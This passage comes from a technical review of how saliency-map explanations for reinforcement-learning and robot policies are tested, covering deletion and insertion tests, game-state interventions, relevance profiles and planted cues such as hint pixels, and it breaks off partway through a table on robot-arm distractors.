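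Huber, Limmer and André found that some of their agents gave the completely covered frame a strongly negative value, and that others sometimes gave it a higher value than the real frame. They had considered rescaling every curve to start at 0 and end at 1. But the rescaling inverted the curve whenever the covered frame had the higher value, and the spread of the advantage scores on Pac-Man rose from at most 1.4 to as much as 165.

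Comparing a saliency map with a random one removes some of this effect, because both tests hide the same number of pixels. But the test restores scattered pixels when it follows a random map, and usually compact patches when it follows a saliency map. Halfway through, about half of the ball's pixels are visible with a random map, while probably all or none are visible with a patch-based map. A fairer baseline would use patches of the same size in random places, or a real saliency map from another frame.

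*Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) tests models that describe images in words. It scores only the first 10%, 20% or 30% of the pixels, because the effects of large masks and unnatural images may dominate later in the test. This makes sense for deletion, where the early images are still mostly intact. But in an insertion test, the early images are the least natural, since 70% to 90% of the pixels are still covered.

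### Realistic fills

Another option is generative inpainting, in which a second network fills the hidden area with plausible content. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes it as a way to keep images close to the training data. Researchers have used it on medical images to replace diseased tissue with healthy tissue.

For a game, it is unclear what the inpainting network should paint. If it replaces a Pong ball with background, the screen looks clean, but a rally without a ball hardly ever occurs. If it paints whatever is most likely, it may put the ball back, because the enemy's paddle and the older frames in the stack show roughly where the ball is. The policy's output then stays the same, and the test rates the ball as unimportant even if the policy relies on it completely. The painted object also has to move consistently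 through all four frames.

Filling pixels with an empty background can still give the policy information. For Seaquest, Zuo and colleagues used a fixed fill that combines the empty sea with the background of the oxygen bar. If the policy treats an empty bar as a lack of oxygen, covering the gauge signals that the submarine is in danger.

### Learned masks

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, object that a constant colour adds unwanted information to the image and that blurring misses the shape of objects. They prefer a learned mask, which can follow an object's outline. But multiplying the frame by the mask turns the hidden part black, so the policy still receives an unnatural image.

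Learned masks also make the tests less independent. Zuo and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on six agents, recording the probability of the chosen action. In Super Mario Bros., VisionMask scored 67.6% on the insertion test, against 38.0% for RISE, 21.4% for SARFA and 20.2% for local blurring. RISE did slightly better on the deletion test, where lower is better, with an area of 18.9% against 20.4% for VisionMask. VisionMask scored best on both tests in every other game or simulator.

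VisionMask learned its masks with the same fill that the tests then used. SARFA scored low, although it had done well on the advantage in the earlier Atari tests. A mismatch in fills may explain this. Zuo and colleagues used SARFA's published code, which probably blurs the hidden area, while their test filled it with the background colour. In the earlier tests, a similar mismatch cut SARFA's score in Pac-Man from 1.70 to 0.23. Zuo and colleagues also did not include random maps, so the insertion scores in their driving simulator, which ranged from 22.1% to 25.8% across the six methods, don't show whether any method did well.

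Zuo and colleagues also varied the fill in Super Mario Bros. The background colour gave the best insertion score, 67.5% compared with 51.7% for black, but black gave the best deletion score, 16.8% compared with 20.4% for the background colour. Changing the fill changed both how the masks were trained and how they were tested, so we cannot tell from these scores which masks were more faithful.

For image classifiers, *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network directly on the deletion and insertion scores. A high score after this training shows only that the training worked. If the classifier responds strangely to certain half-blank images, the network can learn to produce those images.

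### Training the policy on masked frames

Another option is to train the policy on masked images rather than make those images more natural. During training, random parts of each observation are hidden, and the network also receives the mask, which shows what is missing. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows why this helps. If the masks are independent of the image, the network learns to average over what the hidden part could have been. Suppose the ball is hidden, and the Q-value of "left" is 5 if the ball is on the left and 3 if it is on the right. If both positions are equally likely, a network that minimises its squared error will output 4.

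The approach has worked on text. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) trained text classifiers on inputs with parts removed. Judging by the classifiers' accuracy, this made such inputs much less off-distribution. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) built a large language model using masked words throughout training, so that inputs with a word masked to explain an output resemble its training inputs.

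*EXPOSURE* (Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that play tic-tac-toe and a 4 × 4 version of Minesweeper. These games have only 9 and 16 squares, so one can compute exact Shapley values from all 512 or 65,536 combinations of visible squares and check the explanations against them. For the expected return, the explanations' rank correlation with the exact values was 0.67 in tic-tac-toe and 0.80 in Minesweeper. The usual alternative, training a separate network to imitate the agent on masked inputs, reached 0.63 or 0.49 in tic-tac-toe, depending on the opponent, and 0.66 in Minesweeper.

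The agent won 75.5% of its Minesweeper games, compared with 49.5% for a baseline, so the training did not make it play worse. But the rankings were far from perfect even in games this small, and Farhadyar and colleagues note that larger observations will need faster calculations and tests that work without exact answers.

Masked training has two further drawbacks. It produces a new policy, so it cannot explain an existing one. It can also split credit between correlated features. Suppose the ball and the enemy's paddle in Pong are always at the same height, and the policy normally relies only on the ball. After masked training, the network can infer the position of a hidden ball from the paddle, so hiding either one alone doesn't change the action. Shapley values would give each half the credit. That correctly describes what information is available, but it doesn't show which object the policy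 uses when both are visible.

### Moving the pixels instead of hiding them

An early test on a driving network did not blank out any pixels. The network, NVIDIA's PilotNet, learned from recordings of human drivers to turn an image from a front-facing camera into a steering command, 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) wanted to know which parts of the road image determined the steering.

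The method averages the activations in each convolutional layer. Starting at the top layer, it enlarges the average to the size of the layer below, multiplies it by that layer's average, and repeats the process with the result down to the image. The maps marked lane lines, the lower edges of parked cars, and the grass beside an unmarked road. But the calculation leaves out the fully connected layers, which turn the convolutional activations into a steering command. Replacing those layers' weights with random numbers would not change the map, so the method would necessarily fail that part of the weight randomisation test.

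To test their saliency maps, Bojarski and colleagues marked every pixel above a threshold and expanded the marked area by 30 pixels, a distance they chose by experiment. They then shifted the marked area, the rest of the image, or the whole image sideways, and recorded the median change in steering over 200 images. Shifting the marked area changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the rest had a much smaller effect.

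Shifting the highlighted pixels gives better evidence than blanking them, because a shifted lane line is still a lane line and because shifting the whole image shows how large a response to expect. PilotNet's training also included images altered to look as if the car were off-centre, so a shifted view was not entirely unlike its training data. However, cutting out and moving pieces of the image leaves seams and gaps, which could also affect the steering.

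The test supports a fairly weak conclusion. A margin of 30 pixels around every marked spot may include most of the visible structure in the image, leaving mainly sky and road surface in the "background". The paper doesn't report how much of the image the marked area covered, and it doesn't compare the marked area with random areas of the same size or with the output of an edge detector, which would also have marked the lane lines. Because all the marked objects moved together, the result shows only that something in the marked area controls the steering. The parked cars, for example, could be irrelevant on a road with clear lane lines.

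### Running the task again

The tests described so far record the policy's output for a single frame. A changed action may not matter if the policy corrects it a moment later, but even a small change may ruin the task. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) therefore ran deletion and insertion tests on whole tasks with OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model that controls a simulated robot arm.

Kim and Park removed whole inputs instead of pixels. The policy has four inputs: two cameras, the arm's own position readings and a written instruction. They divided each of 30 tasks into three to six phases and treated each input during each phase as one block. They then replaced selected blocks, reran the task from the same starting point and recorded whether the robot succeeded. The score in this deletion test is the loss of success, so a higher score is better.

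| Ranking of the blocks | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values for task success | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Loss of success when one block is replaced | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Ranking blocks by the immediate change in the action, which is close to what most saliency maps measure, did much better than ranking them at random but worse than ranking them by Shapley values. Replacing one block at a time did about as well as the Shapley values on deletion but poorly on insertion. The insertion scores are all low because the robot can rarely finish a task with five or fewer blocks intact.

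The choice of fill mattered less in Kim and Park's camera tests than in the Atari tests. They tried an average image, grey, blur and noise, and the rankings from different fills had correlations between 0.73 and 0.82. This agreement may not hold for maps of individual pixels. Covering a whole camera image removes most of its information whatever the fill, but a small patch leaves the rest of the scene visible, and the policy may react to the patch itself. *VLA-Trace* (2026), which masks objects and other regions in a robot's camera images, averages its main results over several fills, which can hide differences between them.

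## Does the highlighting follow an object when the game state is altered?

Pixel tests edit a finished picture, so they risk giving the policy an image unlike any it has processed before. A more direct way to test the suspicion that a Breakout policy aims at tunnels is to move the tunnel in the game itself, let the game draw a normal frame, and check whether the bright patch has moved too. Atrey and colleagues used such state interventions to test the conclusions people draw from saliency maps.

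### Forty-six claims and three experiments

Their survey shows why such tests were needed. Only three of the 46 claims it examined came with further experiments, and none of the 21 claims based on gradient maps did.

*Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (2018) accounts for 17 of the 46 claims, so the sample is lopsided. One of its claims is that an Enduro agent, which has to overtake a set number of cars, "celebrates in advance". The claim is based on the highlight moving from the cars to the counter when 13 cars remain.

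Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they added a pellet next to its usual path. The agent went past without eating it. When they turned a formation of ships upside down in Space Invaders, that game's agent kept firing from the left edge and failed to clear them. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for oxygen. They ran more games and found that it died mainly of suffocation.

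Other claims can't be tested as stated. Atrey and colleagues give the example of a Seaquest diver that an agent supposedly "misunderstood as an enemy". It is unclear what observation would count against this. The claim would be testable if "misunderstood" meant, for instance, that the agent would take the same action if an enemy were in the diver's place.

The template that Atrey and colleagues recommend for such claims forces this kind of precision:

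concept X is salient ⟹ the agent has learned representation R, which results in behaviour B

For the tunnel claim, X is the bricks, R is the ability to recognise a partly finished tunnel, and B is moving the paddle to send the ball towards it. Each part suggests its own test. One can move the tunnel and check whether the highlight follows it and whether the ball goes there.

### Three ways to change an image

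Atrey and colleagues sort changes to an image by what else changes with the pixels.

| Kind of intervention | Game state | Concept being tested | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Same | Same | Adding noise to the picture |
| Semantics-preserving | Changes | Same | Mirroring the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Changes | Changes | Teleporting the player to a new position |

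Most saliency methods blur or cover pixels in the image without changing the game state, such as the ball's position.

A fat-hand intervention changes more than the variable being tested. Suppose someone tests whether an agent reacts to nearby enemies by teleporting the player next to one. This changes the player's surroundings and available paths as well as its distance from the enemy, and any of these changes could explain a new action. Whether an intervention is fat-handed depends on the question, and teleporting the player would be a reasonable way to test whether the policy depends on the player's position.

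For their tests, Atrey and colleagues wanted to make semantics-preserving changes, but the standard Atari emulator offers no practical way to do so. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) describes a replacement that rebuilds Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders from scratch. A researcher can pause a game at any frame, export its state, edit it and resume play. To check that the copies were close to the originals, Tosch and colleagues trained 30 agents per game in each version. Scores and rankings were broadly similar, although the copy of Space Invaders has only the first level.

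Atrey and colleagues trained agents to play Breakout and Amidar with A2C (advantage actor-critic), an algorithm that trains one network to output both action probabilities and a state value. For each altered state, they computed gradient maps, local blur maps and object maps. They measured an object's saliency as the average score in a box around it.

### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

In the first case study, the original frame had a bright patch on a tunnel through the brick wall. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the patch faded as they moved left and grew stronger as they moved right. Since the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, and in other frames they mirrored the bricks alone or the whole scene. The patch did not reappear in the same form on the new tunnel.

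They conclude that the presence of a tunnel does not by itself cause the highlighting, which depends heavily on the tunnel's location. This counts against the claim that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels wherever they are. It is much weaker evidence about the map, because the test assumes that a policy should treat a tunnel on the left like one on the right.

Suppose a policy's preference for moving left is 3L + 0R, where L is 1 if there is a gap on the left of the wall and R is 1 if there is a gap on the right. A faithful map gives the left gap a score of 3. Mirroring the game state moves the gap to the right, where the map gives it a score of 0. The highlight vanishes because the policy doesn't respond to a gap on that side.

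Real networks can easily respond differently to the same object on different sides of the screen. A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, but the fully connected layers above it have separate weights for each location. If an agent digs its tunnel in the same corner in nearly every game, training does little to make the network respond the same way to a tunnel in the other corner.

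Tosch and colleagues found behaviour of this kind in a Breakout agent trained with PPO, an algorithm closely related to A2C. They gave the agent walls in which one column had only one brick left and measured how long that brick survived, repeating the test for every brick. An agent that aims at unfinished tunnels should finish them in a roughly symmetrical pattern. This agent cleared one central column very quickly, and the column to its left and some bricks at the upper left a little more slowly. The remaining bricks all took about equally long. In the games the researchers watched, the ball went to predictable places whatever the wall looked like.

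That evidence comes from a different agent, so it doesn't prove that the A2C policy was also asymmetric. One could test this by filling the gap in the game, in both the original and mirrored scenes, and measuring how much the action probabilities change. If they change a great deal in one scene and hardly at all in the other, the asymmetric map was right. The case study compares saliency maps only with each other, so it cannot distinguish a faulty map from a faithful map of an asymmetric policy.

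### Faking the score in Amidar

Amidar resembles Pac-Man. The player walks along a grid of tracks, earns points for each segment it covers for the first time, and dies if it touches an enemy. In the agent's saliency maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the player itself. One explanation is that the agent uses the score to track its position along a memorised route.

Atrey and colleagues tested this by changing the displayed score in four ways. They followed the first 1,000 steps of play, with 50 runs per condition. For each step they took the differences in reward and in saliency from the unaltered game, then correlated the two. These are the results for object maps:

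| Manipulation | Displayed score | r | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent reset | Back to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Random | New number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Fixed | One number from 0 to 200 for the whole game | 0.041 | 0.20 |
| Decreasing | 3,000 at first, then 1 to 20 less at each step | 0.119 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

All four manipulations affected the reward to differing degrees, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score display hardly changed. The correlations between changes in reward and changes in saliency were −0.10 to −0.02 for blur maps, and 0.26 to 0.29 for gradient maps in the three conditions with a reported value. Even the largest accounts for only about 8% of the variation.

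The paper's text calls all but one of the object-map correlations insignificant, but its table has only one insignificant value, for the fixed score. Neither version matters much, because the p-values correspond to about 1,000 independent measurements and successive steps of a game are far from independent. Some of the correlation may also come from how the paper handles deaths. After a death, it holds the reward constant and sets the saliency to zero, so both diverge from their values in the unaltered game.

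Atrey and colleagues infer that the same saliency map is compatible with very different play. That is correct, but it isn't a fault in the map. A policy might turn left at a junction when the display shows 40 and right when it shows 60, and blanking the display might disturb its output equally in both cases. If someone freezes the display at 60, the agent turns right at the wrong junction and meets an enemy. The map still highlights the display exactly as brightly as before, and it should, because the policy relies on the display just as much.

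The saliency map highlighted the score display, and the experiment confirmed that the agent depended on it, since changing only the display changed how the agent played. The map did not show what kind of dependence this was.

The agent may not be following the memorised route that the hypothesis describes. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained agents on their own editable version of Amidar and made small changes before play began. When they filled in one of the 88 track segments, the agent earned about a tenth of its usual reward, even though it had slightly less left to do. After changes like this, the agent mostly stood still. These agents were deep Q-networks, not A2C agents, but the results show that a small change can disrupt an Amidar policy.

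A displayed score of 0 on a half-finished board also cannot occur in normal play, so the agent may fail because the screen looks strange rather than because it navigates by the score. One could separate the two explanations by displaying the score from another point on the agent's usual route. If the agent navigates by the score, it should make the moves that belong to that point, but there is no particular reason to expect those moves if it is only confused.

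Altering the game state reduces the off-distribution problem but does not remove it. The game can draw every altered frame, but the situation may still be one the agent could never have reached. One way to check is to compare the activations in the network's last hidden layer with those for training frames. Witty and colleagues did this and found that the altered states in which the agent played worst were the farthest from anything in training.

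### Moving the enemies closer

Enemies in Amidar also light up at times, and to someone watching the maps, those near the player seem brighter. This suggests that the agent has learned to spot close enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames of a game and compared each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player, measured horizontally plus vertically. They then moved salient enemies closer or farther away and measured again. If closeness makes enemies brighter, the slopes and correlations should be negative. For object maps, they were:

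| Enemy | Slope, observed | r, observed | Slope, enemy moved | r, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.001 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| 2 | −0.001 | −0.298 | 0.013 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.119 | −0.008 | −0.022 |
| 4 | −0.008 | −0.275 | −0.011 | −0.028 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.047 | −0.033 | −0.063 |

The value of −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint. Its p-value of 0.35 would fit a correlation of −0.030 in 1,000 frames. That leaves one enemy that was clearly brighter when near and one that was slightly brighter when far away. When Atrey and colleagues altered the game state to move the enemies, they found no relation between distance and brightness.

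The paper describes the observed data as showing no correlation between an enemy's distance and its brightness, but in its blur maps all five enemies were brighter when near, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, only enemy 1 still showed the pattern, and only weakly (r = −0.126). Distance itself therefore seems to have little effect. Enemies may come close at particular points on the agent's route, and those points may make them bright.

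The moved-enemy results are less precise than the observed ones. For enemies 2 to 5, the reported correlations and p-values imply only about 110 to 150 measurements each, too few to rule out a weak correlation such as −0.1. For the gradient maps, the paper reports a correlation of 0 and a p-value of 0 for all five enemies. No regression can produce that combination, so these entries are best ignored.

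A saliency map can be faithful to a policy even if it doesn't brighten as an enemy approaches, because the agent may not be watching for close enemies. In ordinary Amidar the enemies follow fixed loops, so an agent can survive by learning a safe route. Tosch and colleagues tested an A2C agent against enemies that moved randomly or chased the player. It did surprisingly well even when the enemies started close by, because it used its jumps early to get past them. Without jumps, it died quickly unless the enemies kept to their usual loops. Tosch and colleagues concluded that such agents may have memorised the enemies' paths rather than learned to avoid them.

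In all three case studies, the human explanation fails or remains unproven, though the map could still be faithful. This fits Atrey and colleagues' advice to treat saliency maps as an exploratory tool, not an explanatory one. Researchers can use the maps to form hypotheses, then test them with experiments on the game.

Researchers can also start from a hypothesis about behaviour and use the map as one more check. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) does this with VPT, an agent that plays Minecraft. Its gradient maps passed both the weight randomisation test and a test with randomised training data. When the agent was offered a choice between a real tree and a "villager-tree", an imitation that includes one of the game's characters, the map was slightly brighter on the real tree. In another run the agent attacked the imitation and then opened its inventory, as it normally does after attacking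 a tree. The map highlighted the first item slot although the inventory was empty, so a highlight can evidently fall on a place where the policy usually finds something.

### Turning the maps into a measurement

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues try to use saliency maps for more than generating hypotheses. They reduce each map to one number per object and track these numbers throughout training. They call each number the agent's "attention" to that object, but it is computed with layer-wise relevance propagation and is unrelated to the attention weights in transformers.

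The calculation has two stages. The first passes the network's output back to its last hidden layer, which has 512 units in the Atari networks, and keeps the units that together receive 90% of the relevance. The second passes each of those units back to the pixels and adds up the relevance inside each object:

h(o) = average over observations of [sum over units k of Rₖ × Rₖ(o)]

Rₖ is the relevance of unit k to the output, and Rₖ(o) is the relevance of object o to unit k. If two units have relevances of 0.6 and 0.4 to the output, and the ball's relevance to them is 0.5 and 0.25 respectively, the ball's score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4.

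Beylier and colleagues average over 50 labelled observations in which every object is visible and none overlap. This answers the complaint that researchers pick a single striking frame and read too much into it. They use the same 50 observations for every agent and every stage of training, so a change in the score must come from the network's weights, whereas an edge detector would give the same result each time. Because training starts from random weights, each curve also compares a random network with a trained one.

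Ten agents were trained with each of four algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. A2C and PPO learn from recent play, while DQN and its variant QR-DQN store past steps in a replay buffer and reuse them many times. In Breakout, relevance moved from the bricks and the score display to the ball and paddle before the agents' scores noticeably improved. Later, the bricks' share of the relevance diverged between algorithms, ending at about 60% in DQN and QR-DQN agents but only about 20% in A2C and PPO agents.

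### Recoloured bricks and a second ball

The divergence led to a prediction that could have failed: changing the bricks should hurt DQN and QR-DQN more than the other two. Beylier and colleagues changed the bricks' colour and measured the relative change in reward:

Δr = (reward after the change − reward before) / reward before

An agent whose score drops from 400 to 20 has a Δr of −0.95. During training, Δr approached −1 for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which altered a similar number of pixels. This had no measurable effect on any of the four algorithms, so the DQN agents did not fail at every colour change.

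A second experiment strengthens the case because it varies the bricks' relevance within one algorithm. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the replay buffer affected this relevance, so they trained DQN and QR-DQN agents with buffers of 100 to 1,000,000 steps. The bricks' share of relevance rose from about 25% to about 60% with large buffers. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents.

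Atrey and colleagues found this sort of evidence missing from nearly all the claims they surveyed. Relevance in Breakout also predicted which agents a given change would damage, whereas saliency in their Amidar experiment could not predict which false score would do the most damage. The two findings are compatible, since a measure of how much an agent relies on an object need not predict how the agent will respond to each change in it. The recolouring doesn't show what the DQN agents use the bricks for. They might be tracking gaps in the wall, or might just have learned to expect certain colours at the top of the screen.

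For the second case study, the researchers built a Pong game with two balls. In the first version, only the first ball affected the reward. In the second, the agent also gained a point each time it hit the second ball and lost one each time it missed. They trained 50 A2C agents on each version. The first ball got more relevance in the first version, and the second ball got more in the second version. In 100 trials where an agent could reach either ball but not both, 20 agents from each version mostly went for the ball with more relevance. Swapping the balls' colours made no difference.

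Most of this could have been predicted from the rewards alone. More interestingly, agents in the first version still gave some relevance to the worthless ball and sometimes chased it, although the rewards gave them no reason to. A score table would not reveal this. The published comparison is between group averages, so we don't know whether the individual agents with the most relevance on the worthless ball also chased it most.

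The third case study is the least convincing. A simulated arm with 26 muscles had to press one of four buttons, depending on the colour of a screen. The agents relied more on proprioception, the sense of the arm's own position and movement, than on vision. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had memorised where the buttons were. When they trained new agents with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres, the buttons received more relevance (p = 0.009). But the new agents performed far worse, with an average score of −4.5 against 76.4, and a repeat with gradient maps gave a similar but inconclusive result. A more direct test would be to shift the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones and see whether they reached for the old positions, which would confirm the suspicion.

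### Relevance to what?

Beylier and colleagues repeated their main Atari and Pong analyses using gradients, smoothed gradients and local blurring in place of relevance propagation. The saliency maps again favoured the bricks for DQN and QR-DQN and the same ball in Pong, but the percentages varied. In Pong, all three methods put more than 60% of their saliency on the background, much more than relevance propagation did. Smoothed gradients also exaggerated the saliency of the bricks for A2C and PPO.

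The agreement offers limited reassurance, because the repeats measure how the last hidden layer responds to each object and leave out the output layer. The blur version, for example, uses the squared change in that layer's activations. Replacing the output layer's weights with random numbers would not change its results, so it cannot show whether an object affects the choice of action. The main version takes the output into account, but in A2C and PPO the same hidden layer feeds both the action probabilities and the state value, and the profile doesn't separate the two. For the bricks and the balls, the evidence connecting the profile to what the agents do comes from the behavioural tests.

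An object's share of relevance also depends on its size. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the Pong ball, its share was already much higher at the start of training, before the agent had learned anything. If the bricks have a 60% share and the ball a smaller one, it is therefore risky to conclude that the policy relies more on the bricks. Comparing the same object across agents or across training, as in the recolouring experiment, largely avoids this problem.

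The profile also covers only labelled objects, and Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss relations such as distance and speed. For example, it could show that enemies matter to an Amidar agent, but an average over 50 frames would not show whether they matter more when they are close.

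## What happens when the cue a policy relies on is known in advance?

In the Breakout and Amidar experiments, researchers had to infer from an agent's play what it relied on, and often couldn't be sure. They can reduce this doubt by planting a cue, which means adding a feature to the images, or controlling an existing one, so that they know whether the policy depends on it. They can then check whether a saliency map misses a cue the policy uses or highlights one it ignores.

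### A benchmark with known answers

*Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) compares maps of a policy's attention with expert masks of the task-relevant objects, and treats poor overlap as evidence of a shortcut. The poor overlap may come from a shortcut, but a faulty map of a sound policy would overlap just as poorly.

The clearest model for a better test is SMERF, an image classification benchmark introduced in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022). The experimenters choose the rules that networks are trained to follow. Each image is 64 × 64 pixels, with up to three white objects at random positions on a black background: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. Under one rule, the label is 1 if the large box is present. Under a more complicated rule, the label depends on the large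 box if the small one is present, and on the letter if it isn't. Two of the seven rules depend on a single object, and the other five depend on combinations.

They also checked that each network had learned its rule by testing it on new images of every combination of objects the rule covers. Comparing images that differed in only one object confirmed which objects changed the answer. They then measured what share of a map's total score fell on the objects that mattered in each image, and counted more than half as a success.

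For the two simple rules, most methods passed on average, but plain gradients, smoothed gradients and guided backpropagation failed. For the five complicated rules, every method did worse, and some marked irrelevant objects about as strongly as relevant ones. Integrated gradients, one of the best methods overall, highlighted essentially every object whatever the rule, so a viewer could not work out the rule from the maps. Adding irrelevant objects also made the maps worse, even when the rule stayed the same, and photographic backgrounds made them worse still.

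The measure heavily penalizes noisy methods. The large box covers 100 of 4,096 pixels, so if the average background pixel scores one-fortieth as much as the average box pixel, the background accounts for half the total. This may partly explain why plain gradients failed. But the maps were also worse for complicated rules on a second measure, which uses only the brightest pixels. The benchmark did not include methods that hide patches of the image, such as occlusion or local blurring, which researchers often use for games.

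### Hint pixels in Atari games

In 2018, Greydanus and colleagues planted a cue in Atari games by adding a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame. The brightness of these pixels encoded an expert agent's most probable action. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's choices, which the agents could do from the hint pixels alone. They trained control agents the same way but gave the hint pixels random values, so these agents had to use the game itself.

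After training on 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human baselines. Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the agents with real hints from the others by watching them play, but the saliency maps, made with their local blur method, differed clearly in all three games. The maps of agents with real hints highlighted the hint pixels.

The control agents make this a much better test than a single striking map. Both kinds of agent received hint pixels in the same place, so an edge detector would have marked them in both. The difference between the maps must therefore come from what the networks learned. The experiment tests for a missed cue in the agents that rely on the hint and for a false highlight in the control agents.

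The test was easy, though, because the hint pixels were small, stood out clearly and never moved, so a local blur could destroy the information in them. They also gave the agent new information in each frame, which its memory could not fully replace. Memory can more easily replace the sight of a ball on a predictable path, and the same method did not highlight the approaching ball in Pong. Greydanus and colleagues give example frames but don't measure how much saliency fell on the hints. In some frames, the maps of the agents with real hints also marked the ball. These agents may have used both cues, or the maps may have been wrong about the ball, and we can't tell which from the experiment.

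### What viewers made of the maps

Greydanus and colleagues also asked 31 students at Oregon State University to compare two Breakout agents, one trained with real hints and one control. The students first watched videos of both agents without saliency maps, then the same videos with maps. Each time, they said which agent had the more robust strategy. The student counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

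| Videos | Can't tell | Agent with real hints | Control agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without maps | 5 (16.1%) | 15 (48.4%) | 11 (35.5%) |
| With maps | 5 (16.1%) | 8 (25.8%) | 18 (58.1%) |

The right answer is the control agent, because the other depends on its hints. Most students chose the wrong agent before seeing the maps and the right one afterwards, and many explained that the first agent attended mainly to "the green dots". But 13 of the 31 still did not choose the control agent. If the 26 students who picked an agent the second time had been guessing, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time. Every student also saw the maps second, so some of the change could come from watching the same videos twice.

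The students did better when asked what information each agent mainly used. Without maps, 67.7% said the agent with real hints used the ball, while with maps the same percentage said it used the hint pixels. For the control agent, the share who named the ball fell from 41.9% to 32.3%, probably because its maps also marked the paddle and the bricks.

### A planted cue may go unused

Greydanus and colleagues inferred from the training set-up that their agents relied on the hints. They are very likely right, since the hint almost reveals the expert's move, but they describe no test in which the hints were wrong or missing. They could have measured how often each agent followed the hint by lighting up the one for "left" when the expert would have moved right.

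In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language-action models on two simulated robot tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The tasks differed both in where the robot had to pick up a bowl and in the camera's viewpoint, so a policy could identify the task from the viewpoint and ignore the written instruction.

To test for a shortcut, they paired the instruction for one task with the viewpoint of the other. They counted a shortcut if the gripper was nearer the wrong bowl position when it first closed. Among policies trained on the same data, π0 and π0.5 took the shortcut, but the much smaller SmolVLA did not at any of the three sizes of viewpoint difference. Replacing SmolVLA's vision-language model with another generally made it more prone to shortcuts.

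If someone had planted the viewpoint cue and assumed that every policy used it, a faithful map of SmolVLA would have looked like a failure. Viewpoint is also hard for any map to show because it changes the whole image and isn't located in any one region. Even a faithful map of a policy that relies on viewpoint may not reveal that reliance.

Gerigk and colleagues used the measured shortcut rates to check another kind of explanation. They averaged the network's final internal activations for each of the two training situations, then compared the activations h for a crossed situation with both averages:

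action margin = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

Here c_task is the average for the situation with the same instruction, and c_cue is the average for the situation with the same viewpoint. If h lies 3 units from c_task and 1 unit from c_cue, and the averages are 4 units apart, the margin is (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5. A positive margin means the activations are closer to those for the viewpoint's task. Across 21 combinations of policy and viewpoint difference, the margin ranked the combinations by shortcut rate well (Kendall's τ = 0.83), with roughly nine in ten pairs in the right order. One could test a saliency method the same way, by checking whether it gives a cue more weight in the policies that depend on it more.

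*PerturBot* (2026) measures both unwanted and missing reliance with pairs of edits. A null edit changes the input but not the correct action. A causal edit changes the correct action by a known amount, which the researchers obtain from two expert recordings that start in the same state. R is how strongly the policy responds to null edits, and S is the fraction of the required change it makes after causal edits. With both limited to between 0 and 1, the score is

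GF = 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

A policy that makes 80% of the required changes and has an R of 0.1 scores 0.85. A policy that ignores the input has an R of 0 but scores 0, because its S is also 0. This formula measures the policy, not a saliency map, but the same edits would also provide a known answer to check a map against. A feature that the policy responds to should be bright on the map, even when the response is a mistake.

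### Distractors in front of a robot arm

A map should also mark an object that disrupts the policy. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues trained two simulated robot arms, Fetch and Jaco, to reach for a red ball. The agents received a 64 × 64 camera image, and some also received their joints' positions, angles and velocities. Half of the conditions used domain randomisation, which here meant changing the colours and textures of everything except the target at every step. The researchers trained five agents under each condition.

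Dai and colleagues first tried the local blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues, but some agents mistook the blurred spot for the target, so the method was creating the effect it measured. They then replaced the blur with a patch from an average of many frames, which roughly shows the scene without the object. The maps below use this fill.

One test added a red cube to the scene, the same width and colour as the ball. The most revealing comparison is between two kinds of Jaco agent, both trained without domain randomisation, that differed only in whether they received joint readings.

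| Jaco agent | Success without the cube | Success with the cube | Saliency on the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without joint readings | 99.5% | 27.4% | Large |
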